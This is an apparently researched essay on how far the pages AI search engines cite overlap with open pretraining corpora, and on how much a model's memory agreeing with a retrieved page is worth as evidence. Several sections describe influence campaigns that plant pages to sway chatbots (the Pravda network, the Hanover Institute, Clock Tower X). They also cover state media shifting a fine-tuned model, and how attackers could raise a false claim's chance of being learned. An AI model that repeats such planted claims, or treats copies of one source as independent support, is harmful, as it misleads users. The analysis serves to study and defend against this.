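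Paris and colleagues tested the assumption of uniform random draws. They treated the web as an urn from which each crawl draws a fraction $c$ of the items, while a fraction $\alpha$ survives from one crawl to the next. If all items behave alike, the share of one crawl that reappears $t$ crawls later should be

$$g(t) = c\,\alpha^{t}$$

The same two numbers do not predict, as they should, how fast the total count of distinct items grows as crawls accumulate. The two kinds of data gave different values of $c$ and $\alpha$ for Common Crawl's domains, and also for the pages of the German Academic Web, an archive that starts from about 150 German academic homepages. Adding the permanent core described earlier removed most of the disagreement, but some remained because the items outside the core didn't all behave alike either.

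They didn't fit the model to individual Common Crawl pages, so the right numbers for the popular ClueWeb22 pages are unknown. It is still possible to see how much the answer moves. Let $k$ be the share of pages that every snapshot contains, $b$ the share that no snapshot can contain, and $c$ the chance for each of the rest. After $n$ snapshots, the combined share is

$$k + (1-k-b)\left(1-(1-c)^n\right)$$

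Chen and Koudas provide one hint about $b$. They tried to download every page that AI systems had cited in their study of home internet questions. Their crawler obeyed robots.txt and waited between requests, much as Common Crawl's does, and got usable HTML from 63.2% of 39,059 addresses. The other 37% is a rough guess at the share a polite crawler can never get, since it may include pages that had vanished or failed only that once. All the rows below start from 12% in one snapshot.

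| Assumption about the pages | Share in 20 snapshots combined |
|---|---|
| Every snapshot has the same pages | 12% |
| 10% always captured, the rest by chance | 43% |
| 5% always captured, 37% never, the rest by chance | 59% |
| 37% never captured, the rest by chance | 62% |
| All captured by chance | 92% |

An older measurement also falls in the middle. *Characterization of Search Engine Caches*, from 2007, looked up pages sampled from Ask, Google, MSN and Yahoo in the Internet Archive and found 46% of them on average, ranging from 41% for Yahoo to 52% for MSN. The Internet Archive isn't Common Crawl, and the web has changed a lot since then, but this is an actual count of search engine pages in an archive built up over many crawls. About half seems a reasonable guess for popular pages that have been online for a couple of years, but it is only a guess.

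Newer pages have had fewer chances to be included in Common Crawl. A page published six months before the last snapshot a developer used could be in about six snapshots. Even if each snapshot independently had a 12% chance of including the page, its chance of being in at least one would be 54%, compared with 92% after twenty snapshots.

### What filtering leaves

Training filters then remove most of the crawled pages. Even the 500-character minimum that Visokay and colleagues used let through only 54.7% to 63.1% of captures, depending on the crawl. Capturing a page more than once doesn't much improve its chances, because a page that fails the filters once will usually fail again for the same reason.

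The rates given earlier for raw Common Crawl pages are a rough guide to how much a full pipeline keeps. FineWeb's filters kept 8.7% of those pages, and C4's kept 15.3%. Both pipelines select for English, and only 28.1% of the pages were in English, so they kept roughly 31% and 54% of the English pages.

Multiplying these pass rates by the range for popular pages suggests that a filtered corpus contains between about 4% of them (one snapshot, FineWeb's filters) and about 50% (20 independent snapshots, C4's filters). If the combined snapshots contain 60% of popular pages, the share would be about 19% for FineWeb and 33% for C4. These estimates could be too low, because popular pages are probably better written than random ones and may pass the filters more often. They apply only to English pages, since a popular page in Polish, for example, would have almost no chance of entering either corpus.

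### Pages that search actually shows

ClueWeb22 gives every page in a sample equal weight, but a search engine shows some pages thousands of times and most of them never. Bharat and Broder normally sampled pages by sending queries to a search engine, which favours long, content-rich pages. They also had direct access to AltaVista's index, and in preliminary tests, pages picked from it at random overlapped less with other engines. Pages that come up in searches may therefore be in Common Crawl more often than the average indexed page.

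The overlap is harder to estimate for AI search. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) found that the 25 most-cited domains received between 16% of citations (Copilot) and 32% (Perplexity), while 72% to 88% of the cited domains were cited at most twice. An overlap figure weighted by citations would depend heavily on whether a few large sites allow Common Crawl's crawler.

Reddit received 13% of Gemini's citations in the study by Chen and Koudas. Reddit refuses crawlers but licenses its posts to Google, so recent threads would count as missing from Common Crawl even though Google can train on them. For Google, the Common Crawl figure would therefore be too low by up to 13 percentage points on the study's questions.

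A figure for one AI engine may not apply to another, because their source lists overlap little. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, sent 15 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on June 6, 2026. On the ten prompts for which all four gave sources, they together cited an average of 43.4 different addresses per prompt, while the broadest single engine averaged 18.8. Of the 528 addresses in the full set, 509 came from only one engine and none from more than two.

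Some of this could be an artefact of comparing exact addresses, as Tannenbaum did. If one engine adds a tracking tag to its links, the same page counts as two. But 89% of the sites also each came from only one engine, which tracking tags can't explain. The choice of prompts is a bigger problem. All 15 were about software for measuring visibility in AI search, a market crowded with competing marketing pages, and Tannenbaum's own company sells such software. The engines would presumably agree more on a question with one obvious authority.

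Chance also accounts for some of the difference. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) repeated 32 Swiss consumer questions up to ten times on each of four AI engines. When the same engine answered the same question twice within 24 hours, the two lists of sources had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the topic. If the lists are equally long, roughly half to 60% of the sources in one also appear in the other. Comparing engines on one run each therefore overstates their differences, but not nearly enough to explain Tannenbaum's average similarity of 0.008 between engines.

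Ordinary search engines also differ in their results. *A Comparison of Source Distribution and Result Overlap in Web Search Engines* (Yagci, Sünkler and colleagues, 2022) compared the top ten results for 3,537 trending queries in Germany and the United States. The overlap between Google and Bing was always under 32%. Metager, a German service that combines results from other engines, including Bing, reached 78% overlap with Bing. AI products that buy results from the same index might resemble each other more than Tannenbaum's four did.

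Chen and Koudas found that AI systems' searches almost never returned the pages that Google or Bing returned for the same question. This was true even of Gemini, which uses Google Search. ClueWeb22, as a sample from one engine's index, is therefore a poor guide to what ChatGPT or Gemini shows today.

### Search results looked up in a crawl

One earlier experiment came close to measuring the share of search results in Common Crawl, but the paper doesn't report that share. Komeili, Shuster and Weston built a chatbot that wrote its own search queries for *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (2021). In most of the tests, the system sent the query to Bing and looked up the text of the returned addresses in a table made from Common Crawl. The researchers did this to compare Bing's ranking fairly with a retriever that searched the same text.

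The chatbot couldn't use any page missing from the table, so the researchers must have had the data to count the misses. They report the quality of the chatbot's replies but not the share of Bing's results that the lookup found. That share can't be worked out from the replies, because a chatbot can answer well with one good page out of five.

The share would have been hard to interpret anyway, because a page missing from the table could have been absent from the crawl or dropped by an automatic filter. The table held only the English pages from the November 2020 snapshot that the filter judged closest to Wikipedia in style, about 109 million in all. Komeili and colleagues did release the human conversations behind the project, in which people with a search engine chose useful pages from 29,500 different addresses that anyone could now look up in Common Crawl.

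### The study that would settle it

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have checked whether the pages that AI engines cite appear in a crawl or an open training corpus. Most of the material for such a study already exists. Common Crawl publishes an index of the addresses in each snapshot, FineWeb can be searched, and Chen and Koudas say they have released their data, which includes 39,043 cited addresses on 7,234 sites. That would be enough to calculate a precise figure for questions about home internet in the United States. A general figure would require questions from many subjects and languages, including obscure questions such as what year a small bridge opened.

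Researchers measuring this overlap should put each question to several engines and repeat it perhaps ten times, because the sources change so much between runs. They should record the pages the search returned as well as those the answer cited, since a page can influence an answer without being cited. Replaying questions through the companies' APIs, as Chen and Koudas did, shows which pages the search returned.

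Next, the researchers would remove tracking tags and other variations from the addresses, look them up in every snapshot from before a chosen training cutoff, and count only successful fetches. Because a page may have changed since it was crawled, they would also have to compare the archived text with the sentence that supports the answer. If the town's historian added the year 1911 only last month, an older capture of the page doesn't contain the claim. They would then search for the supporting text in FineWeb, Dolma 3 and other open corpora, both at the original address and elsewhere.

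To find out whether cited pages differ from the rest of the web, researchers could also look up uncited pages from the same sites in Common Crawl. Chen and Koudas already have 5,262 never-cited pages from the internet providers' own sites that could serve as this comparison. A sample of known false or planted pages would show whether such pages appear in training data more or less often than genuine ones.

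The results should cover all four measures, separately for each engine and for old and new pages, because a single average would hide the differences. For example, if 60% of citations but only 30% of distinct pages were in a corpus, a small number of often-cited pages would account for much of the overlap, and a user would see a shared page about twice as often as the page count suggests.

Even this study would measure overlap only with open corpora. A page missing from all of them could still be in the training data for GPT or Gemini, obtained through the company's own crawler or a licence. OpenAI and Google could run the same comparison on their own indexes and training data, and report the percentages without publishing any pages.

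## The same claim in both places through different pages

Suppose the town's history site had blocked every AI crawler, so no training corpus contained its page. A regional newspaper took the year 1911 from the page for an article on old bridges, and a news agency sold the article to forty other papers. A volunteer added the year to the bridge's encyclopedia entry, citing one of those papers, and a travel site translated the entry into German. A model was then trained on the encyclopedia entry and some of the newspaper copies. When the user switches search on, the engine returns the history site. The training data and the search result have no page in common, but the wrong year in both comes from the same mistake.

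Syndicated articles, mirrors (complete copies of a site at another address) and scraped pages (copied without permission) are easy to spot because they mostly keep the original wording. Paraphrases and translations are harder to spot because they keep only the claim. Encyclopedia entries can be the hardest to trace, because they reduce a whole page to one sentence and the footnote may lead to an intermediate source, in this case a newspaper that never checked the year.

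Counts of the pages that Common Crawl and search indexes share understate how often a claim is in both, because different pages can make the same claim. Nobody appears to have measured by how much. Agreement alone doesn't prove copying, since two writers who each looked up the right year for an event would also agree. A shared unusual mistake is better evidence, because two pages that give the same wrong year probably have a common origin.

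### What duplicate removal catches

Developers can find exact duplicates by comparing fingerprints of the texts. To find near-duplicates, they often split each text into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and compare the two sets of sequences using Jaccard similarity, the measure described earlier for pairs of snapshots. If the similarity is above a threshold, they keep only one of the texts.

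The table shows how this works for two pages of 600 words each, assuming that no sequence occurs twice on the same page.

| What the two pages have in common | Shared sequences | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except one word in the middle | 591 of 601 | 98% |
| One copied paragraph of 40 words | 36 of 1,156 | 3% |
| The same claim in different words | Almost none | About 0% |

If the town's historian changes only the year, the old and new versions of the bridge page fall in the first row. The software treats them as copies and might keep the wrong one. A newspaper article that copies one paragraph from the history site, including the year, falls far below any sensible similarity threshold, as does a paraphrase, so the software keeps both. Because duplicate removal compares wording, it can merge two pages that contradict each other while keeping fifty that repeat one source.

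How many duplicates get removed also depends on which texts the software compares. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl snapshot but not across snapshots. Removing them across the whole collection would leave 58 million articles, so each article appeared about twice on average.

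That count covers only the outlets' own websites. Articles that other sites copied or reworded would add to it, and the reworded ones may matter more for what a model remembers. Chang and colleagues found in their experiments that paraphrases helped a model recall a fact in new wordings, and duplicate removal leaves paraphrases in place.

### State media at other addresses

Li and colleagues define state media broadly, to include editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC. These outlets supplied only 0.19% of the pages in the English crawls of 2025, but 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur ones. In such languages, a few newsrooms can easily be the source of both what a model learned in training and what a search returns.

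The sources of the English pages have also become less varied. Outlets under state control supplied 39% of the state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump, which began in late 2024, mainly to independent outlets refusing crawlers.

They also tested retrieval, using questions about territorial disputes. When a model received articles from one country's state media, its answers shifted towards that country's claims, and English-language articles had the strongest effect. As with DeepResearchGym, the articles came from FineWeb, so a model could retrieve text it had also trained on.

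To find copies on other sites, researchers have to match texts instead of domains. Waight, Yang and colleagues did this for Chinese in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They searched CulturaX, a large corpus derived mostly from Common Crawl, for documents that shared five-word sequences with text coordinated by the Chinese state. The state texts were state-scripted news and articles from the app Xuexi Qiangguo, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*.

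About 3.1 million documents matched, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. They made up 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, but the share was as high as 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. The higher figure is more relevant to someone asking a chatbot about Chinese politics.

Li and colleagues counted by domain and found that state media supplied only 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb-2. The text match gives a share about eight times as high. The difference doesn't cleanly measure copying, because the two corpora and the definitions of state media differ. Stock official phrases could also produce matches between documents that have no closer connection. Still, one would expect text matching to give a higher share if much of the material circulates outside official sites. Brandon Stewart, one of the study's authors, describes "the same phrasing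 moving through newspapers, apps, reposts, and ordinary webpages" in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026).

Models have also memorized some of this text. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases, and the models completed them correctly 3–10% of the time, at least as often as phrases from ordinary web text. Messing, a co-author, repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 phrases of each kind and found substantially higher rates. A model that completes a phrase correctly has probably trained on the wording, but the test doesn't show which of the many copies it trained on.

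To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave Llama-2-13b, an open model with 13 billion weights, additional pretraining on it. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original's nearly 80% of the time. Additional pretraining on other Chinese text had a weaker effect, according to Princeton SPIA. This is good evidence that state-coordinated text can shift a model, but it doesn't show how much such text shifted any commercial model. Documents in a concentrated final round of training probably have more influence than the same documents scattered through trillions of words.

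The evidence from commercial models is less direct. Nine annotators compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and in 75.3% of comparisons they rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. Across 37 countries, models' answers were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. But independent Chinese writers may also be more favourable to China's government than English-language writers are, so a difference between languages isn't enough to show that copied state media caused it.

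Independent outlets can also pass on state media's wording. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* estimated that when other Russian outlets used a quotation after a state-controlled outlet had, the earlier use caused the later one in 24.2% of cases on average. For Radio Echo Moscow, an independent station, the figure was 24.7%.

In the other three quarters, the outlets would apparently have used the quotation anyway, perhaps because their own reporters heard the same speech. Their articles are then independent evidence that a minister said something, but they all rely on him for whether it is true.

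### The Pravda network

The Pravda network deliberately publishes pro-Russian claims at many web addresses. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. It consisted of more than 190 websites in multiple languages, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open model for European languages. The sites mostly republish material from sources such as Russian state media and Telegram channels. A claim that appears on the network's French and Polish pages can therefore look like two reports from two countries when both come from one post.

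Some disinformation researchers argue that the network exists mainly to influence AI training data, a strategy they call *LLM grooming*. They point to its huge output and small human readership. The main reply is that chatbots mostly cite the network's pages when few other pages address the question, a situation called a data void. On that view, the citations result from missing coverage rather than a change in the model.

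The reply seems to explain the citations better, because a link to one of the sites shows that search found the page, but not whether the model was trained on it. The reply doesn't rule out an effect through training, which would also be strongest on subjects with little other text. Chatbot answers with search on can't separate the two explanations, so researchers would have to ask models about the network's claims with search off, and include subjects that reliable sites cover well. If the claims still appeared more often than in a comparable model whose corpus excluded the network and its copies, that would be evidence for grooming.

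Blocking 190 domains would also leave in place the state-media reports and Telegram posts that the sites copy, along with any copies elsewhere. The developers of TildeOpen went further and filtered Russian-language data by topic. *TildeOpen LLM* explains that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, such as LGBT rights, so Russian pages on them mostly express a single position. Even when those pages have different authors and share no wording, their agreement is weak evidence, because anyone who disagreed would have risked prosecution.

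### The Hanover Institute

In August 2026, the Guardian investigated the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that presents itself as an American research institute. The site published 124 reports, totalling more than 560,000 words, between August 6 and 14, according to *124 reports in nine days*, Ynet's summary of the investigation. Nearly every headline was a question someone might ask a chatbot. The Guardian found no legal entity, street address or named researcher behind the site.

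The Jerusalem Post reports that the site discloses its government funding and says it therefore doesn't call itself independent or neutral. Its materials come from Piro, a New York production company. Piro's US foreign-agent filing (2026) lists the client as Havas Media Germany, acting for Israel's government advertising agency.

The reports show that many documents can rest on little evidence. Eighty-eight of them cite the same 2022 academic study, about antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of European media outlets, a total of 454 times. Some of these reports are on unrelated subjects, such as land registration. If a model trained on one of these reports and retrieved another, the two would match on the study, however little it had to do with the question.

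Hanover says that Piro files every report with the US Justice Department. The department publishes such disclosure filings as PDFs on its own site, so each filed report also has a copy on a government domain. A filter that blocked Hanover's domain would miss that copy, although many text pipelines skip PDFs.

News coverage of Hanover follows the same pattern. *Pro-Israel website publishes hundreds of reports to shape responses of AI chatbots* (Cakirtekin, 2026) gives the same counts as Ynet, and both took them from the Guardian. A chatbot that had learned the figure of 124 from one article and retrieved the other would seem to have two sources for it, but both articles repeat the Guardian's count.

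No one has shown that Hanover's reports changed the answers any model gives without searching the web. The first report appeared after Common Crawl's July snapshot. Some could be in the August snapshot, but a developer would still have to train a new model on it. The Guardian did find that ChatGPT could retrieve the reports. When asked for recent research by the Hanover Institute, ChatGPT linked to four of them and warned of controversy over who funds the institute. The question named the institute, so this is weak evidence about how ChatGPT answers ordinary questions about Israel.

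Clock Tower X, which works for the same German intermediary, started a related campaign earlier. Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager, runs the firm. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that the firm built nine websites to supply AI systems with material and tested them on an imitation AI platform. Ynet reports that seven of the firm's sites appeared 294 times in Common Crawl's July index.

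At the survival rates estimated earlier for English pages, about 90 of those 294 captures would pass FineWeb's filters and about 160 would pass C4's. Both counts are well below the roughly 500 insertions that moved Graf and colleagues' smallest model by 3 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the campaign's pages are much longer than the texts in that experiment and cover many subjects. More snapshots could add to the total.

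Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) says the campaign is working, citing disinformation experts who reviewed the news outlet Drop Site's analysis of chatbot queries and training data. Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" but declined to provide data. The campaign may be influencing chatbot answers, but finding its sites in a training corpus and their claims in those answers wouldn't show that training was responsible, because the chatbot could have found the same pages through search.

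### When a model's own text comes back

404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes Hanover's essays as AI-written. If so, a model produced text for other models to retrieve. Models can also retrieve AI-written text that was not published as part of a campaign.

Suppose a travel blogger asks a chatbot for an article about a town. The chatbot generates it from training data, without searching, and the article says the town's bridge opened in 1911. She publishes it without checking, and a search engine indexes it. A month later, someone else turns on search and asks the same chatbot when the bridge opened. The chatbot finds the blog and answers 1911 with a link to it. The blog got the year from the model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence for the date.

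The blog post copied the year from the model. It looks independent because it is newer than the model's training data, but a page's publication date can show only that the model didn't learn from the page, not that the page didn't copy the model. When a developer trains the next model on a crawl that includes the post, the new training data has one more text that gives 1911.

If the model invented the original year, the blog post becomes the first web page to state it. Someone tracing the claim back would reach the post and find no earlier source. Checking the claim with a different company's chatbot wouldn't help much once both chatbots can retrieve the post.

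Visokay and colleagues provide the best current figures on the amount of material for such loops. They estimate that about 24% of sufficiently long pages in the August 2026 Common Crawl snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022, and since January 2025 it has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year. They used labelled test texts and crawls from before 2022 to correct for the errors of two AI-text detectors. An uncorrected detector would have flagged many pages from years when hardly anyone used such models.

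These pages are most common on obscure sites. The share was 27.5% on the least central domains and 11.6% on the most central ones, and the difference remained after adjusting for language, page length and type of domain. The share was also higher for English pages than for pages in other languages. Because AI search favours well-known sites, the share among its results for popular questions is probably below 24%. A question about a small town's bridge leads to obscure sites, where the share is highest.

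Even there, the 27.5% includes pages where a person supplied the facts and a model only improved the English, so it is not the chance that a page repeats a model's claim. The history society might have used a chatbot to tidy up its page after checking the town's records, and that page would still be independent of the model. The prevalence figures show only that the opportunity for a loop is large and growing. To measure the loop itself, researchers would have to find pages whose claims came from a model's memory, then see how often search returns them to users of the same model or a similar one.

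### Checking sentences instead of addresses

Stolfo (2024) made an early attempt to measure overlap at the level of claims in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*. He gave language models questions and relevant passages, then split their answers into sentences. For each sentence, he checked whether any of those passages supported it and whether any document in the model's pretraining data did.

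Checking a sentence against an entire training corpus would have been impractical, so Stolfo converted the sentence and the corpus documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picked the five documents closest to the sentence. A second model judged whether each one supported the sentence. Documents could count as support even if their addresses and wording differed, and address comparisons and duplicate removal miss such matches.

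For Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, about a quarter of the sentences had support in both places. The test used ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. About 44% had support in at least one place, so more than half of the supported sentences had it in both.

That result can't be applied to web search. The retrieved passages came from Wikipedia, which is also in Pythia's training corpus, so a large overlap was almost guaranteed. Pythia 12B is also a weak model by current standards, and more than half of its sentences had no detected support. Some of those probably had support that the method missed, since it used only five documents. Human annotators agreed with the method's judgments in 82% of the cases they checked.

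A claim can have support in both the training data and the retrieved passages without the two sharing a source. Stolfo mentions common knowledge as another explanation, and there is support almost anywhere for the claim that Paris is in France. Support in both places also doesn't show that the model had learned the claim in training, because the retrieved passages were in its input when it wrote the sentence.

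The study of cited pages outlined earlier could use this method if researchers also asked each question with search off. Comparing the supporting text in the training corpus with the retrieved page would be the hardest step to automate. Someone would have to follow citations, compare dates and look for shared quotations or mistakes to judge whether the two texts had a common origin. For the bridge, that would mean following the encyclopedia's footnote to the newspaper and asking the reporter where the year came from.

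## How much agreement between memory and a retrieved page is worth

Suppose the person asking about the bridge first heard the year 1911 from a neighbour and thought it had an even chance of being right. With search off, the model also answers 1911, and with search on, it finds a page that gives the same year. How much more confident this should make her depends mainly on how often the model's memory and the page would both give 1911 if that year were wrong. A shared source can make such false matches ten times as common without changing how often the memory or the page is wrong.

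### The rule for two reports

Let $R$ stand for "the retrieved page asserts the claim" and $M$ for "the model asserts the claim from memory". The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so even odds are 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each observation:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid R, M)}{P(\text{false} \mid R, M)} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(R \mid \text{true})}{P(R \mid \text{false})} \times \frac{P(M \mid R, \text{true})}{P(M \mid R, \text{false})}$$

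This holds for dependent sources as well as independent ones, because the probability of seeing both $R$ and $M$ is always the probability of $R$ times the probability of $M$ given $R$. The usual mistake is to treat memory as an independent source and use $P(M \mid \text{true})/P(M \mid \text{false})$ as the last ratio, which describes how memory performs on claims of this kind in general. The last ratio should describe how memory performs on claims that the retrieved page already makes, and especially how often it repeats them when the page is wrong.

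Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, derived the same rule for a layperson deciding whether a second expert's agreement should count. He considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds nothing, because they would also agree if the guru were wrong. The last ratio is still 1 if a follower adopts only 80% or 40% of the guru's views, as long as he adopts true and false ones at the same rate. Goldman calls such a follower a *non-discriminating reflector*.

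If a model learned a claim only from the page it later retrieves, its agreement with that page is almost no evidence that the claim is true. Filtering and training do little to favour a correct year over a wrong one, so the model would be about as likely to agree with the page if the year were wrong.

### The bridge from even odds

The numbers in this example are illustrative. If 1911 is right, the page gives it with probability 0.8 and memory with probability 0.6. If 1911 is wrong, each gives it with probability 0.05. Starting from even odds, the page alone multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.05, or 16, for a probability of 94%. If memory were independent of the page, it would multiply them by another 0.6/0.05, or 12, for odds of 192 and a probability of 99.5%.

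Now suppose memory and the page share a source, so that when the page is wrong, memory gives the same wrong year half the time. $P(M \mid R, \text{false})$ is then 0.5, and agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The odds rise to 19.2, a probability of 95%, which is barely higher than with the page alone.

It may help to count cases. The table imagines 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones.

| | True claims | False claims, independent errors | False claims, shared source |
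|---|---|---|---|
| Page asserts the claim | 800 | 50 | 50 |
| Memory asserts the claim | 600 | 50 | 50 |
| Both assert it | 480 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Odds when both assert it | | 480 to 2.5, or 192 | 480 to 25, or 19.2 |

The first two rows are the same with and without a shared source, so a developer who tested the model's memory and its search results separately would get the same error rates in both cases and couldn't tell which one applied. To find out, the developer would need to record both answers to the same question.

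The order in which she consults memory and the page doesn't affect the final odds. If she starts with memory, the odds rise to 12, or 92%, and the page then multiplies them by 1.6, which again gives 19.2.

She still has to read the page, because the chatbot's second answer may also come from its weights. If it does, the agreement could be worthless even if the model never trained on the page.

### From overlap to the value of memory

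The value of 0.5 assumed a strong shared source. To connect it to overlap, let $\lambda$ be the chance that the model trained on the false page, and $q$ the chance that it then gives the page's wrong year from memory. If it didn't train on the page, it still gives that year with probability 0.05, through some unrelated mistake. Then

$$P(M \mid R, \text{false}) = \lambda q + (1 - \lambda) \times 0.05$$

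With $\lambda = 0.14$ (the share of a search engine's most popular pages found in one Common Crawl snapshot) and $q = 0.5$, this comes to 0.113. Agreement from memory then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.113, or about 5.3, and the final probability is 98.8%. The table gives the factor for other values.

| Chance that the model trained on the false page ($\lambda$) | $q = 0.1$ | $q = 0.3$ | $q = 0.5$ |
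|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 11.5 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| 14% | 10.5 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

A modest overlap leaves memory with much of its value, at least in this example. But the 14% chance that the model trained on the page applies before she knows that the answers match. If the year is wrong and both memory and the page give it, that chance rises to 0.07/0.113, or 62%. False matches come disproportionately from shared pages because two wrong answers are more likely to be the same when they share a source.

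Neither $\lambda$ nor $q$ is well known. The 14% is for popular pages in 2022, before any training filters, whereas $\lambda$ should describe false pages that a search returns. For a page that appeared once in training, $q$ may be very small, because the effect of a single exposure tends to fade during later training. If the page leaves no trace, $q$ falls to the background rate of 0.05, and agreement with memory is worth the full factor of 12 regardless of the overlap.

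### When someone planted the page

Someone who plants a false claim can raise $\lambda$ by keeping it online for a long time on sites that admit training crawlers, and can raise $q$ by repeating it in different words. At $\lambda = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$, memory multiplies the odds by only 1.3. No experiment described so far has reached such values, and the results with small models suggest that a high $q$ would take a lot of repetition.

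The page also becomes weaker evidence, especially in a data void, where few other pages compete with it. If the chance that she finds a page giving 1911 when 1911 is wrong rises from 0.05 to 0.4, the page multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 16. With a factor of 1.3 from memory, this gives odds of about 2.6, or 73%. If she doesn't know about the attack and treats the sources as independent, she will be 99.5% sure.

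The average overlap therefore doesn't put an upper limit on the risk under attack. Suppose one in ten of the false pages that searches return is planted and has $\lambda = 0.9$, the rest have the earlier value of $\lambda = 0.14$, and $q = 0.5$ for all of them. Then $P(M \mid R, \text{false})$ is about 0.147 on average, and agreement from memory multiplies the odds of truth by about 4.1. That factor is reasonable for a user who doesn't know which pages are planted, but a system that relies on it will be badly overconfident on the questions an attacker has chosen.

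### True claims share sources too

The calculation so far assumes that a shared source raises only the chance of a false match. But a model can also learn the right year from the page that the search returns, which raises $P(M \mid R, \text{true})$. If a shared source raised that probability from 0.6 to 0.8, memory would multiply the odds by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, instead of 1.2. This correction is usually small, because sharing can raise the numerator by at most two thirds, from 0.6 to 1, while it can raise the denominator twentyfold, from 0.05 to 1.

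This effect matters more for obscure facts, and there it makes agreement less valuable. Let $t$ be the chance that a model which didn't train on the page gives the right year, and $f$ the chance that it gives the page's year when that year is wrong. If the model is equally likely to remember the page in both cases, the factor is

$$\frac{P(M \mid R, \text{true})}{P(M \mid R, \text{false})} = \frac{\lambda q + (1 - \lambda)t}{\lambda q + (1 - \lambda)f}$$

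For a well-documented bridge, $t$ is large and the shared page hardly changes the numerator. For the small town's bridge, the model may have almost no way to learn the year except from that page. With $t = 0.03$, $f = 0.003$, $\lambda = 0.14$ and $q = 0.2$, independent agreement would be worth a factor of 10, but the actual factor is about 1.8. This is much less than the earlier 5.3, even though the overlap is the same and the model is less likely to remember the page.

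In the extreme case, no other source exists and $t = f$, so the factor is exactly 1, however small $\lambda$ and $q$ are. The model will rarely give the year, but when it does, its answer adds no evidence beyond the page. So low overlap protects a user only if the model could have learned the truth some other way.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Agreement among followers could count as evidence if they chose reliable sources to follow. A newspaper editor, for example, might copy a year from the town's history site without checking it because the site has been right for a decade. If editors copy reliable sites more often than unreliable ones, true claims spread further, and finding a claim in many places is some evidence for it. In the formula, $q$ and $\lambda$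 are then higher for true claims than for false ones. A program that copies pages automatically doesn't select for reliability, and someone planting a false claim copies it on purpose.

Another reply is to assume independence until there is evidence against it. The philosopher John Pollock suggested this to Goldman, who rejected it because experts in one field are so often influenced by the same third person. That seems at least as true of web pages. A reader who can't trace a claim is safer assigning some probability to a common origin than assuming there is none.

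### A memory built from many pages

Models usually learn from more than one page about a subject, which can make memory worth more or less than the calculations so far suggest. If the training data includes several independent pages with the right year, the model is less likely to repeat the false page's year, so $q$ falls. Memory would then reflect many sources that the user never reads, and its agreement with a retrieved page could be strong evidence.

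The effect reverses if the other pages copied the false one, because each copy gives the claim another chance to enter the training data. $\lambda$ then has to cover the page and everything derived from it. Suppose the false page has three copies, and each of the four texts has an independent 14% chance of inclusion. The chance that the model trained on at least one is 45%, which lowers memory's factor from 5.3 to 2.4, with $q$ still at 0.5. With ten texts, the chance is 78% and the factor is 1.5. Repetition would also raise $q$, so the factors might be even lower.

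Calculating the right factor for a real answer would require knowing which pages the model learned the claim from, which of those copied each other, and how training combined them. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, show how hard this is even with three people. In their example, Alex and Jessie each tell Danny that a storm is coming, and you hear only Danny's report. How much his report is worth depends on whether Alex and Jessie heard the same forecast and on how Danny combines what they tell him.

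The standard tool for such problems is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each. But whoever builds the network has to fill in Danny's table by hand, including the effect of the dependence, which the network was supposed to calculate. A model's memory poses the same problem as Danny, with thousands of pages in place of two friends. The factors in this section therefore help show which inputs matter, but nobody can currently compute the correct factor for a particular chatbot answer.

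### When repetition still adds something

Reports from a shared source can add evidence if they are noisy. In another example from Pilditch and colleagues, you start with even odds on a storm, and weather forecasts are right 80% of the time. Alex's report that a storm is coming raises your belief to 68%. Jessie's matching report raises it to 82% if she used a different forecast, but only to 76% if both used the same one.

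Even when both friends read the same forecast, the second report adds something because either friend might misreport it. (The figures fit an 80% chance that each friend reports it correctly.) When both say the same thing, you can be surer of what the forecast said. Reports from more friends who read the same forecast would bring your belief closer to 80% but never above it, because that is what you would believe if you had read the forecast yourself.

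Someone who opens the bridge page can see that it gives the year as 1911, so she learns nothing more when a memory derived from the same page agrees. Agreement is more useful if she reads only a chatbot's summary, because it makes a misreading or a random invention less likely, but it still can't make her surer of the year than the page itself would.

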